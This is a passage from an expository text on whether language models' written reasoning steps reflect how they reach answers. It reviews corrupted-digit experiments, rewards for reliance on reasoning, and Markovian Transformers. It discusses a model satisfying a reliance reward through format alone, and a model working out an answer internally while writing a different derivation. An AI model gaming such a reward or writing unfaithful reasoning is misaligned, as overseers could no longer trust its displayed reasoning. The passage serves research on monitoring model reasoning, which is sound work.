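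Written steps stop helping a model if their content is bad enough. In the experiments with damaged solutions described earlier, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, also replaced digits at random. With 70% of the digits replaced, the student model averaged 62.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 66.3% after training on intact solutions and 56.7% before this training. With every digit replaced, it averaged 2.7%. Placeholder text helped Llama little on Countdown, and rows of dots didn't help Lanham's model, which had never trained on them. So better scores after training on written steps don't prove that the model follows the steps as a reader would, but in ordinary mathematics the content of the steps still has some effect.

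### Training for the link itself

Developers can train for the missing property more directly. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzles on which CIR had fallen almost to zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers, before training it with the usual reward. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy also rose. Imitation had apparently given the model useful steps that the reward could build on. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without reducing accuracy or requiring another model's explanations.

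*Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning, but even the measure it rewarded did not improve. The paper's explanation is that damaging the reasoning also disrupts the format, so a model can score well by needing some text where the reasoning goes, whatever that text contains. Yu's reward could have the same flaw, but it also made the reasoning more informative to a second model that saw only the text, which a change in format wouldn't do.

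Viteri, Chatain and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the alternative route. Their model reads the question and writes steps, and a frozen copy must predict the answer from the steps alone. The reward is

R = log π(a | s) − log π(a | s′)

where π is the frozen copy, a is the right answer, s is the new text and s′ is what the untrained model would have written. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 35.9% to between 58% and 69% in three runs. On long additions, a model that had listed the numbers and stated a total began to add them one at a time.

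Here the answer must pass through the written steps, so the steps affect it, but they may still not show how the model first reached it. The model that writes the steps has seen the question, and the reward doesn't stop it from working out the answer internally and then writing a different derivation that leads there. Viteri and colleagues therefore claim that the steps are informative, which is a weaker property than being faithful.
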